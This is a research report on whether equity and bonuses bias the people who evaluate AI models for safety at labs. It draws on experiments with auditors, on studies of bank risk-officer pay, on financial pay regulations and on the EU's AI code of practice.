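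Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the work it can measure easily into one job and the work it can't into another, and use stronger bonuses only in the first. At a lab, this is an argument against having the same person build safeguards and judge them, because a bonus for building them would take her attention away from judging them. If the lab split the job, it could pay the builder for results and the judge a fixed wage.

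### Can one employee affect the share price?

One objection is that hardly any of Anthropic's thousands of employees can noticeably change what the company is worth. An employee who owns $3 million of a $1.2 trillion company owns 0.00025% of it. If a week of extra testing costs the company $100,000, her share of the cost is 25 cents.

The objection is right about routine work, since nobody would skip a test to save 25 cents. It also explains why equity gives most employees little reason to work harder and would do little to make an evaluator rush through standard tests. A bonus for her own output would affect her far more, even if it were only a few thousand dollars.

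That reasoning fails for someone whose finding could delay a major release. She owns the same tiny fraction of the company, but the loss is $48 billion instead of $100,000, so her share is $120,000.

Staff concerns sometimes stop a model's rollout. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's list. The case also counts against a simple prediction that equity silences people, since OpenAI's staff hold equity and these researchers spoke up, whatever equity they held. We can't tell from one case how many others stayed silent.

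Market volatility makes the evaluator's $120,000 loss harder to notice afterwards, and may make it feel less important, but does not reduce it on average. A $3 million holding in Anthropic lost about $300,000 on the second day of trading alone. Market swings can go either way, whereas the evaluator would expect her report to push the price down.

Most findings will have less influence than the one in the example, because the evaluator may be one of several contributors to a report and the executives may overrule it. If her finding has a 10% chance of delaying the release, the expected loss on her shares is $12,000. Her chance of preventing an incident falls in the same proportion, so the break-even point stays at 13%. If someone else is certain to report the same danger, she saves no money by staying silent.

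The problem with equity is therefore greatest for the head of a risk team and for a specialist whose test alone could stop a release. A junior evaluator with a 1% chance of causing a delay would face an expected loss of $1,200 on a $3 million holding. She probably owns much less, and would have more reason to worry about her next promotion.

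## Does the way checkers are paid change what they report?

An evaluator's shares may give her a financial reason to keep quiet about a risk, but she may not act on it. Researchers have studied whether financial incentives change what other checkers report, including pollution auditors, accountants and companies' internal auditors. The most convincing evidence comes from India, where economists changed how pollution auditors were paid and then compared their reports with independent measurements.

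### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who sends the report to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to report clean results. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. Properly taking and analysing the samples cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

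Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit, and moved about half of them, picked at random, to the new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
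- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the results were.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers' readings.

To set the second-year fee, the researchers took the gap between the two readings for each pollutant and divided it by the amount the engineers' readings normally varied. They then calculated:

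accuracy score = (average gap for water pollutants + average gap for air pollutants) ÷ 2

A score of zero means the auditor and the engineers agreed. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so the score mainly penalises auditors who consistently report too little or too much pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

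The engineers also repeated readings at some factories that had stayed on the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of airborne dust readings as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor inventing a reading would presumably choose one that passes without looking suspiciously good.

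Across all pollutants, auditors on the old system falsely passed about 29 of every 100 readings. The new system reduced this by 23, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the engineers found.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems, and the same firm reported fewer passes at factories where the central fund paid it, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Higher pay alone does not explain it either, because the new fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor an extra 26,000.

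Factories also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this gap came from a few extremely dirty factories on the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. Those factories also had the most reason to fear punishment, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly above.

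### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A lab that copied only the flat fee could not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, re-checks would have little effect, because an auditor could still profit from a reputation for leniency. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who found that higher wages reduced corruption in Buenos Aires hospital purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

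The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is some separate evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at factories on the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to other factories, just as the bonus began. It had been falling until then, probably because the factories were cleaning up. The bonus is a plausible explanation for the jump, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so another change at the same time could be responsible.

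Tentative evidence also suggests that re-checks help without a bonus. Under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately after engineers had recently re-checked a factory they had audited, perhaps because the firms realised their work could be re-checked again.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had continued. About 30% of factories filed no audit report in a given year, but the rate was similar under both systems.

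The auditors' conflict of interest also differed from the one equity creates, because it came from depending on the factory for future work. Among a lab's risk staff, the closest equivalent is an evaluator whose promotion depends on the head of the product she tests.

### Bias on a fixed fee

The Gujarat auditors could have been lying. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examines whether people can report objectively when they are trying to.

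The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor judged five invented accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half were told to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%.

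This difference of eight percentage points is modest, but it appeared in a written exercise with no real client. The auditors were also alert to bias, because the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

In the second experiment, which varied pay, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first helped their clients publicly, then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. Advisers earned $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of professors had set.

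To earn the $3, advisers should have ignored which side their client was on. But sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role might have influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

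Some advisers received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the sale price favoured their client. A third group received $3 and hoped the client would reward them with up to $10 of future business. How they were paid made no statistically significant difference to their private estimates.

That finding casts doubt on the idea that decoupling makes risk staff objective, since the advisers on a fixed fee were biased too. But it is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter. With only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The sums were also tiny. A sale price $4 million higher was worth $2 to an adviser on the 50-cent deal, whereas the evaluator in the earlier example could lose $120,000 by reporting a risk.

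In a third experiment with another 112 people, every adviser received a fixed $9. Sellers' advisers still gave higher private estimates than buyers' advisers, at $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million. Whether advisers had chatted with their client for a few minutes or had never met them made no clear difference. The advisers were also overconfident. When offered a bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' value, 57% took it, but only 25% were that close.

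The advisers had argued for one side before they had to judge the matter neutrally. An evaluator who has never worked on the product may be less biased than they were. But someone who builds a model's safeguards and has to judge them a few months later is in much the same position as the advisers, even if the lab pays her only a salary.

Reminding checkers why they value their work might help keep pay from swaying their judgment. The dissertation *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment* describes an experiment in which making auditors more aware of their intrinsic motivation for the job counteracted the influence of incentives. These auditors looked for more information that contradicted the conclusion their incentives favoured.

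### Internal auditors who share in the result

Internal auditors resemble a lab's risk staff more closely, because they check their own employer. In *Incentives for dishonesty*, Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with 95 internal auditors at two professional conferences in Germany.

Each auditor had three minutes to find ten wrong answers in a list of 30 sums. They gained a point for each one they found and lost half a point for marking a correct answer as wrong. They then received the correct answers and scored another participant's sheet. They could report any score from −10 to 10, with no consequences for a false report.

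The auditors did this three times under different pay rules. For 50 of them, pay depended on the scores that participants reported for one another, with these results:

| Pay rule | Average true score | Average reported score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each person earns €2 for every point of their own | 5.96 | 6.07 | +0.11 |
| The higher scorer earns €4 a point and the other gets only a small fixed payment | 5.87 | 4.57 | −1.30 |
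| Both earn €1 for every point that either of them scores | 6.16 | 7.17 | +1.01 |

Under the first rule, auditors gained nothing from misreporting, and their reports were accurate on average. They marked their rival down by 22% when competing and their partner up by 16% when sharing the proceeds.

The researchers paid the other 45 auditors according to their true scores, so a false report could not earn them money. These auditors' reports were close to the truth under all three rules, though they marked rivals down slightly. This suggests that the money caused most of the misreporting in the first group.

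The shared rule is most relevant to company-wide bonuses and equity, because the checker gains when the person she checks appears to do well. The competitive rule suggests that if a lab made its evaluators compete with the builders for bonuses, some evaluators might exaggerate the risks.

Even under the shared rule, when auditors could earn more by lying, 35 of the 50 reported the true score, and 29 were truthful under all three rules. The averages moved because a minority misreported by a lot. Eleven auditors gave their partner a perfect ten, when only two partners had earned it.

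A minority can matter a great deal if each person signs off a different danger. False reports rose from 14% under the individual rule to 30% under the shared rule. Suppose five evaluators each cover one kind of danger, and sharing in the company's success gives each of them a 16% chance of understating it. The chance that at least one understates a danger is then:

1 − 0.84⁵ = about 58%

The 16% is only an illustration, because it comes from a game about sums. A real evaluator would face disgrace if caught, which should make her more honest than the auditors in the experiment. But she could also gain far more than a few euros. Balafoutas and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia (2013) in which about a third of people always told the truth, 28% did whatever earned the most, and another 23% lied only when the gain was high.

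A false report under the shared rule also helped the partner and hurt nobody in the room, which may have made lying feel kinder. An evaluator who lets a launch go ahead also helps her colleagues, but the launch may harm people outside the company.

### What auditors report about their own pay

Profit-linked pay is common among internal auditors. In the German experiment, 60% of the auditors had pay that depended partly on their company's success. *Internal auditors' job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* (FM magazine, 2014) describes a survey of 1,600 internal auditors in North America. About half of the heads of internal audit received bonuses based on profit or revenue, as did 39% of ordinary audit staff.

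In the survey, these bonuses were associated with higher job satisfaction and loyalty. The survey's conclusion that they did not compromise objectivity was based on what the auditors said about themselves. The advisers in the Moore experiments badly underestimated their own bias, so an auditor's belief that she is objective is weak evidence that she is.

Omar and Stewart (2015), whom Balafoutas and colleagues cite, found that pay based on company performance significantly affected internal auditors' perceptions of objectivity, while pay based on individual performance did not. The study did not measure errors in real audits.

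Another survey measured how many internal auditors had been reluctant to extend their checks when the circumstances called for it. It used a method that adds chance to the answers, so that no single reply reveals whether that auditor had been reluctant. A sizeable proportion had been, but neither incentive pay nor ownership of company stock made a difference. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing how equity affects checkers. The method makes people more willing to admit bad behaviour, but the added chance makes small differences harder to detect.

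The timing of equity may also matter. Accounting Today's *Audit Committee Comp Influences Auditor Support* describes an experiment in which 56 audit committee members considered an invented dispute between managers and an outside auditor. The researchers told some to imagine that they were paid only in cash, and others that 80% of their pay was in stock options. Those with long-term options were more likely to support the auditor. Audit committee members decide whose account to believe and don't run the tests themselves, but the result suggests that not all equity makes people side with management.

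### Risk managers' pay and bank losses

Company records cover decisions involving real money, but cause and effect are harder to separate in them. Duflo and colleagues mention two studies of credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. In the first, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at the same agency assessed complex bonds backed by pools of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades.

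Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Both studies suggest that commercial ties affect judgment, although the teams and agencies may also have differed in skill or information.

Most research on bank risk managers does not examine whether the way they are paid changes what they report, though it is often used to support changes to their pay. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected information on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised their risk management, and combined it into an index of how strong and independent the risk function was. One component of the index was the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

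Banks that scored highly on the index in 2006, before the financial crisis, held fewer of the riskier mortgage-backed securities and traded fewer derivatives that did not appear on their balance sheets. The journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* reports that these banks also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores were less exposed to extreme losses, known as tail risk.

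In *Financial regulation and securitization* (2009), Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig studied lenders that made home loans and then sold them, which left the lenders with less reason to care whether borrowers could repay. They measured a risk manager's power by her pay relative to that of other top executives, and found that loans were better where her relative pay was higher.

Relative pay measures a risk manager's standing. Senior colleagues may listen more carefully to someone who earns nearly as much as they do, and a bank that pays its risk manager well may take her work seriously in other ways. But the measure does not show whether her pay rises with the bank's profit. Take a bank whose chief executive earns $10 million and whose chief risk officer earns $2 million in salary:

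relative pay = $2 million ÷ $10 million = 20%

If the bank gives the risk officer another $2 million in shares, her relative pay rises to 40%. By this measure she is now more powerful, even though half of her pay depends on the share price. These studies therefore support paying risk staff well and giving them authority, but they can't show whether a lab should pay them in cash or equity.

They do not even prove that a risk officer's standing reduces risk. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments, in which case the bank would have been safer than others even without her. Ellul and Yerramilli reduce this problem by comparing each bank's index with its risk in later years, but a cautious board would probably stay cautious.

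### Finance chiefs and pressure from above

Chief financial officers offer better evidence on equity. They prepare a company's accounts and often own a lot of its shares, so they can influence the numbers that affect their wealth. Unlike risk staff, they help run the business, but they have a similar duty to report bad news accurately.

In *CFOs and CEOs*, Jiang, Petroni and Wang (2010) compared US companies whose finance chiefs and chief executives had stronger or weaker equity incentives. They looked at large accounting adjustments and profits that beat analysts' forecasts, two signs that a company might be managing its reported earnings. Both were more strongly linked to the finance chief's equity incentives than to the chief executive's. This suggests that equity matters most for the person who controls the report. But companies do not hand out equity at random, and large adjustments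 and good results can both be legitimate.

However, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* that finance chiefs mostly gave in to pressure from their chief executives rather than seeking a quick gain on their own shares. They compared companies that US regulators had accused of serious manipulation with similar companies that had not been accused. Finance chiefs in the two groups had similar equity incentives, but chief executives at the accused companies had stronger equity incentives and more power than their counterparts.

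Both findings could be true, because the studies cover different behaviour. A finance chief might slightly skew an estimate to help the company's share price, but commit fraud only when a powerful boss insists. Feng and colleagues were also only able to study companies that regulators caught, which may not be typical.

If the second explanation applies at AI labs, changing risk staff's own pay would leave much of the problem in place. An evaluator paid entirely in cash could still face pressure from an executive whose equity is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

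Claudia Russ Anderson, the senior risk officer in Wells Fargo's community bank division, reported to the head of the business she was meant to check. Staff in the division were under heavy pressure to meet sales targets and opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, brought charges against her and other former executives. It accused her of failing to challenge the division's sales practices properly and of misleading the agency's examiners.

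It is impossible to tell from one case how much her pay influenced her and how much her position did. Even on a fixed salary, she would still have worked for the executive whose sales methods she was supposed to question.

### No test of the three lines as a whole

The research on auditors and risk officers covers individual people and functions, so it doesn't fill the gap Schuett found in the evidence on the three lines model as a whole.

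The model is hard to test. Large banks organise themselves in broadly similar ways because their regulators expect it, so there are few comparable banks without the model. Companies that adopt it voluntarily may have been more careful to begin with. The worst failures are rare, so a company could go years without one whether its risk function works or not.

US banks whose boards had a risk committee before the financial crisis did no better during it than banks without one. Their share prices were just as volatile, for example, and they had as many impaired assets. A committee can exist without much influence, so this result does not contradict the finding that banks with stronger risk functions did better. But it is a reason not to assume that creating the right posts and committees makes a lab safer.

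### What carries over to AI labs

The Gujarat results apply most directly to the outside organisations that labs choose and pay to test their models. A tester who wants more work from the lab has much the same conflict of interest as a pollution auditor. For its own staff, a lab could come closest to the Gujarat reforms by having someone outside the product team choose the evaluator, paying her from a budget that the product team does not control, and having others repeat a sample of her tests.

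Tests for some dangers are easier to repeat than others. If an evaluator reports that a model could not break into a set of test networks, a second team can run the same attacks and compare results, just as the engineers in Gujarat could measure the pollution themselves. A judgment that the model is unlikely to help cause a catastrophe over the next year is much harder to re-check, because two evaluators who disagree may never learn which of them was right.

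The results for factories also depended on what the regulator did with honest reports. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution because they faced closure or the loss of their electricity. A lab could fix its evaluators' incentives and still release dangerous models if its executives ignored the findings.

It is less clear how strongly equity influences evaluators. None of these studies measured what happens when a checker could lose $120,000 on her shares. The experiments used small sums and did not put participants' reputations at risk. The one survey of checkers that covered stock ownership found no effect, and studies of finance chiefs differ on whether the problem was their own equity or their boss. The findings suggest that a personal stake in a good result can bias some people's reports, and that working for one side can bias them even without such a stake.

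A lab could test whether pay affects its own evaluations by randomly assigning some to staff whose pay does not depend on the company's results and the rest to staff with equity, then having a separate team repeat all of them. If the difference in false passes were as large as in Gujarat, where they fell from about 29% to 5%, around 40 independent evaluations in each group would give the lab an 80% chance of detecting it. If false passes only halved, the lab would need about 125 in each group.

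A large lab could reach those numbers over several releases by counting each test separately, but it would need more tests than calculated because tests of the same model are not fully independent. It would also have to choose at random which staff gave up their equity, because volunteers might already be the people most willing to report bad news.

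## What do financial rules require, and do AI rules require the same?

Since 2009, in response to the financial crisis, bank regulators have called for some separation between risk staff's pay and the business they check. Anyone drafting a pay rule for AI labs will probably start from the bank rules, but these mostly concern pay tied to the results of the business area that risk staff check. They contain much less about pay tied to the whole company's results, and an AI lab may have only one sizeable business area.

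### How pay became a matter for regulators

In November 2008 the G20 group of large economies resolved that financial firms should avoid pay schemes that reward staff for taking excessive risks in pursuit of short-term gains, according to JD Supra's *Financial Sector Remuneration in the UK*. In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, gave more detail in its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. The Forum became the Financial Stability Board that same month.

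Until then, the Forum observed, most boards had treated pay and risk as separate subjects. A board committee oversaw the pay of the most senior executives and left everyone else's to management. Human resources departments often ran the pay system formally but had little real power. Senior managers and the heads of business units set bonuses largely by negotiation, taking into account what competitors paid.

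Bank supervisors had overlooked pay too. They focused on whether a bank had good risk controls. This worked well enough when most of a bank's risk came from ordinary loans, which a separate department approved and monitored. Banks then found many more ways to take risk, and control staff alone could no longer counterbalance the people taking it.

A bank could safely pay its traders however it liked only if its controls stopped every trade that was too risky. The Forum said that all controls have limits, and that risk-takers with strong enough incentives can overwhelm, evade or capture them. For the same reason, a lab would be wrong to assume that a good evaluation team makes the research lead's launch bonus harmless.

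Regulators also cared about risk staff's own pay because risk staff influence what their colleagues earn. Regulators wanted banks to pay a trader less than a colleague who made the same profit with less risk, and risk staff help measure those risks. The Forum warned that risk staff would lose their independence if short-term measures significantly affected their own pay. Evaluators at an AI lab would be in the same position if builders' bonuses depended on safety tests.

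Much of the evidence the Forum cited was opinion. In several surveys, more than 80% of market participants thought pay practices had helped risks build up before the crisis, though few thought pay was the only cause. They were answering in hindsight, and about pay in general rather than the pay of risk staff. The rules that followed are a useful precedent, but the experiments with auditors are better evidence on whether separation works.

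The Forum said it did not leave pay reform to individual banks because it expected competition for staff to reverse their changes once hiring recovered. Some banks had already changed their pay, and felt safe doing so because the crisis had left their staff with few other offers. AI labs compete for a small number of specialists, so a lab that moved its evaluators from equity to cash might lose some of them to a rival that still offered equity. A rule for every lab would reduce that problem, though evaluators could still leave for jobs outside the industry.

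### The wording of the rules

The third of the Forum's nine principles requires that staff in financial and risk control have independence and authority, and that the bank pay them "in a manner that is independent of the business areas they oversee". The Forum added in its commentary that people in those front-line areas should not influence risk staff's pay. It also warned that paying risk staff too little could weaken their authority and leave the bank with people not good enough for the job.

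More detailed standards followed in September 2009, for the G20 summit in Pittsburgh. Under Standard 2 of the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (2009), a bank should set the pay of risk and compliance staff independently of other business areas and judge their performance "principally on the achievement of the objectives of their functions". The first requirement is mostly about who sets the pay, and the second is about what it depends on. A bank needs both, because a risk manager whose bonus follows the trading desk's profit has a reason to approve the desk's trades even if the head of the desk has no say in the bonus.

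These international texts are not themselves law. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has pointed out that supervisors in many countries use domestic rules as their legal reference point.

Article 92 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive (*Title VII Prudential Supervision*), as it stood at the end of 2020, required banks to pay staff in control functions for achieving the objectives of those functions, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". It also required the remuneration committee to oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers directly. The EU amended the directive in 2024 on subjects including supervisory powers, sanctions and the branches of foreign banks, according to the European Parliament's *Amendments to the Capital Requirements Directive* (2024).

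The United Kingdom kept the same wording after it left the EU. As of April 2025, it was in rule 8.1 of the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks. The British version also includes the Financial Stability Board's requirement to pay control staff enough to attract qualified and experienced people. Australia's prudential standard on pay, CPS 511, came into force in 2023. It requires large banks to give material weight to non-financial measures when they set variable pay, but still allows them to use financial ones.

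The Federal Reserve and three other American banking agencies published their *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies* in the Federal Register on 25 June 2010. It says that incentive pay for risk and control staff "should not be based substantially on the financial performance of the business units" they review. Their pay should depend primarily on how well they achieve the objectives of their own functions, such as making sure that the bank follows its internal controls. The word "substantially" seems to allow a small link to the reviewed unit's profit, which the European wording does not allow.

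Guidance is weaker than a rule, but banks cannot ignore it, because the agencies can take enforcement action if a bank's incentive pay, or the controls around it, threatens the bank's safety and soundness, particularly if the bank is slow to fix the problem.

Congress sought firmer rules through Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis. It required six federal agencies to jointly write rules on incentive pay at financial firms with assets of $1 billion or more. The agencies proposed a rule in 2011 and a stricter one in 2016. Under the 2016 proposal, larger firms would have had to pay control staff for meeting their own objectives, regardless of how the areas they monitored performed, much as in Europe. Some of the agencies tried again in 2024 without the Federal Reserve. None of these proposals had become a final rule by the end of that year.

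The table compares the provisions on risk staff.

| Text | Link to the business area under review | What pay should mainly depend on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial Stability Forum, Principle 3 | Pay must be independent of the area | Not stated, but pay must suit the importance of the role |
| Financial Stability Board, Standard 2 | Bank must determine pay independently of other areas | Objectives of the risk or compliance function |
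| EU directive, Article 92 | Pay must be independent of the area's performance | Objectives of the control function |
| UK PRA Rulebook, rule 8.1 | Same as the EU | Same as the EU |
| US guidance of 2010 | Pay should not depend substantially on the unit's results | Objectives of the control function |

### Business-area results and company-wide results

Of the four routes by which company profit can enter risk staff's pay, the provisions in the table close or narrow the first, a bonus from the team under review. They also partly address promotion and pay reviews, by keeping the business area out of decisions on risk staff's pay or by having the remuneration committee oversee the pay of the most senior officers. But they do not expressly prohibit a bonus from the company-wide pool or a grant of equity, and none of them mentions bank-wide profit or the share price.

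The European Banking Authority's 2021 remuneration guidelines, which explain how banks should apply the directive, state that control staff's pay should be mostly fixed. Any variable part should follow mainly from control objectives, but may also depend to some extent on the whole institution's performance. A stricter reading of Article 92 might exclude bonuses that depend on group profit, because they do not depend on the control function's objectives.

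The international and American texts leave similar room for profit-linked pay by using words like "principally" and "primarily". Suppose a bank offers a compliance officer a bonus of up to $100,000, with 60% depending on her control objectives and 40% on group profit. The bank could argue that the bonus is based principally on control objectives, even though up to $40,000 depends on group profit.

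Banking rules can require banks to pay their most senior risk staff partly in equity. Under the Financial Stability Board's standards, senior executives and other employees who materially affect a bank's risks should receive a substantial part of their pay as variable pay. A large share of that variable pay, such as more than half, should be in shares or share-linked instruments. The standards contain no exception for the chief risk officer.

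According to an EU regulation, staff who manage a bank's control functions can have a material impact on its risks, because their decisions affect its controls. Article 94 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to pay such staff at least half of any variable pay in shares or similar instruments, with exceptions for smaller banks and smaller bonuses.

So a bank can follow the rules on risk staff exactly and still give its chief risk officer a stake in the share price. Suppose it awards her $600,000 purely for meeting control objectives and pays 55% of that in shares:

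amount in shares = $600,000 × 55% = $330,000

If the share price falls by 30% before she can sell, she loses $99,000. The bank's profit did not affect the size of her award, but it now affects the award's value. A rule for AI labs would have to cover both what a lab bases pay on and what form the pay takes.

### Why banks can live with this

Bank regulators allowed pay tied to company-wide results because their main concern was the trader who makes a quick profit and leaves the bank with the losses. The Financial Stability Board's *Compensation Practices* summarises the aim as aligning employees' incentives with the long-term profitability of the firm. Equity that vests slowly is part of the solution for a trader because it exposes her to the bank's later losses.

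The American agencies also thought that an award based only on company-wide results, such as profit, gives most employees hardly any reason to take imprudent risks, because they can do so little to change those results. The agencies made exceptions for senior executives and anyone else who can materially affect the organisation's overall risks.

That exception fits the evaluator whose finding could hold back a lab's main product. The reasoning that makes pay tied to company-wide results acceptable for most bank staff therefore does little to justify it for her, although it may well apply to her junior colleagues.

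Bank regulators could also rely on large banks having many businesses, whereas a lab's company-wide bonus pool may depend mostly on one family of models. If such a lab copied Article 92 word for word, it could no longer pay evaluators a bonus from the profit of the model they evaluate, but it could pay them from company profit, which would give them almost the same incentives.

Equity makes the gap larger, because it can be worth far more than a bonus. An evaluator might have a $50,000 bonus for accurate work and $3 million in shares. The bonus satisfies the banking rule, since it depends on the objectives of her own function. But a 4% fall in the share price would cost her $120,000, more than twice the bonus. The lab would comply with the rule even though her larger financial incentive would be to protect the share price.

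A regulator could read the banking rules as already covering this case. If the same evaluators check every important model, the "business area they control" is arguably the whole company, and pay in company shares is not independent of the company's performance. A lab could reply that its evaluators check a coding product or a single model, and that the share price reflects everything else it does. Google DeepMind would have an especially good case, because Alphabet's shares also depend on its advertising business. It would be safer to state explicitly that risk staff's pay should not depend on the results of the business they check, the results of the company or its share price.

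### Shareholders and the public

The American agencies accepted that aligning staff's interests with shareholders' often makes a bank safer, but said it is not always enough. They were rejecting a version of an argument that a lab might also make, that equity is harmless because shareholders do not want disasters either.

Their reason was the government safety net. Insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their savings from a risky bank, and a bank short of cash can borrow from the Federal Reserve. Shareholders may therefore tolerate more risk than is safe for the bank. The agencies worried especially about unlikely but very large losses, because shareholders may do less to guard against rare events. They told banks to go beyond shareholders' interests where safety required it.

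AI labs have no deposit insurance, but the agencies' argument still applies to them because a lab's shareholders may bear only a small part of the cost of an incident, as in the earlier example of damage to outsiders.

The agencies might still have let firms pay risk staff in equity. They recommended adjusting risk-takers' awards for risk, paying those awards later and measuring performance over longer periods. They also thought deferred equity could restrain senior executives, but might do less to restrain lower-level staff, particularly at large organisations, because their actions hardly affect the share price.

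Some parts of the banking package could do harm if a lab applied them unchanged to its risk staff. The Financial Stability Board wants a bank's total variable pay to shrink considerably after poor financial results. That is sensible for traders, but if a lab's revenue fell because its evaluators had delayed a dangerous model, the evaluators' bonuses could shrink too. The Board also wants banks to stop employees from using personal hedges to undo the effect of their pay. Applying that rule to a lab's risk staff would create the same problem as extending Anthropic's ban on executive hedging to them.

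### A parallel with research analysts

American rules for research analysts come from a different scandal and deal with a conflict closer to the evaluator's. Analysts at investment banks publish opinions on whether investors should buy a company's shares. The bank may also earn large fees from that company for selling its shares or arranging a merger. A harsh report could cost the bank those fees, just as a harsh evaluation could stop a lab's launch.

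After the technology-stock crash of 2000, investigators found analysts who had praised companies in public and disparaged them in private emails. The industry's self-regulators responded with rules on analysts' independence. The main one is now Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Under this rule, a firm may not base an analyst's pay on a specific investment-banking deal or on contributions to the investment-banking business. A committee with no members from investment banking must review and approve that pay.

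This rule goes further than the banking texts in one respect, because it names the conflicting business and bars its staff from helping to set analysts' pay. But an analyst's pay may still depend partly on the firm's total investment-banking revenue if the firm discloses this in the research report. The analyst must also disclose any financial interest in the company the report covers.

A lab could copy the disclosure with almost no effort by stating on each evaluation how much of the evaluators' pay is in company equity. The executives who read the report would learn little, since they usually own far more equity. An outside reviewer or a regulator might learn something useful, for example that everyone who tested a model for a particular danger had a stake in its release. Disclosure would not change the evaluators' own incentives.

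### What the EU's code asks of AI labs

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the incentives of people who assess a model's risks. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's chapter on safety and security matters only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The Act treats these models as carrying systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm.

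Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) aims to promote a healthy risk culture. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, lists some of the measure's examples. Leaders should set the tone from the top. Staff should have incentives and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments of systemic risk. The company should have internal channels for reporting concerns, and people should use them and get a proper response.

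Signatories therefore accept a general duty to promote a healthy risk culture. Incentives and independence are an example of such a culture, and a lab could try to show that it has one by other means. Even the example is broad enough that a lab might say it encourages unbiased assessments by praising staff who find serious flaws, giving evaluators a separate reporting line, or paying them in cash. These measures would have very different effects on an evaluator with $3 million in shares.

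That breadth also has an advantage over the banking rules, which are more precise about method but less direct about their purpose. A bank can answer a question about Article 92 by showing that a risk manager's bonus does not depend on the desk she checks. The code's example concerns whether incentives encourage unbiased assessments, and not only incentives from one business area, so an official could reasonably ask a signatory how giving its evaluators large equity grants fits with that aim.

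The code is also voluntary, as the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter stress in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Companies that do not follow it can show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, such as demanding information or recalling a model, were due to start a year later.

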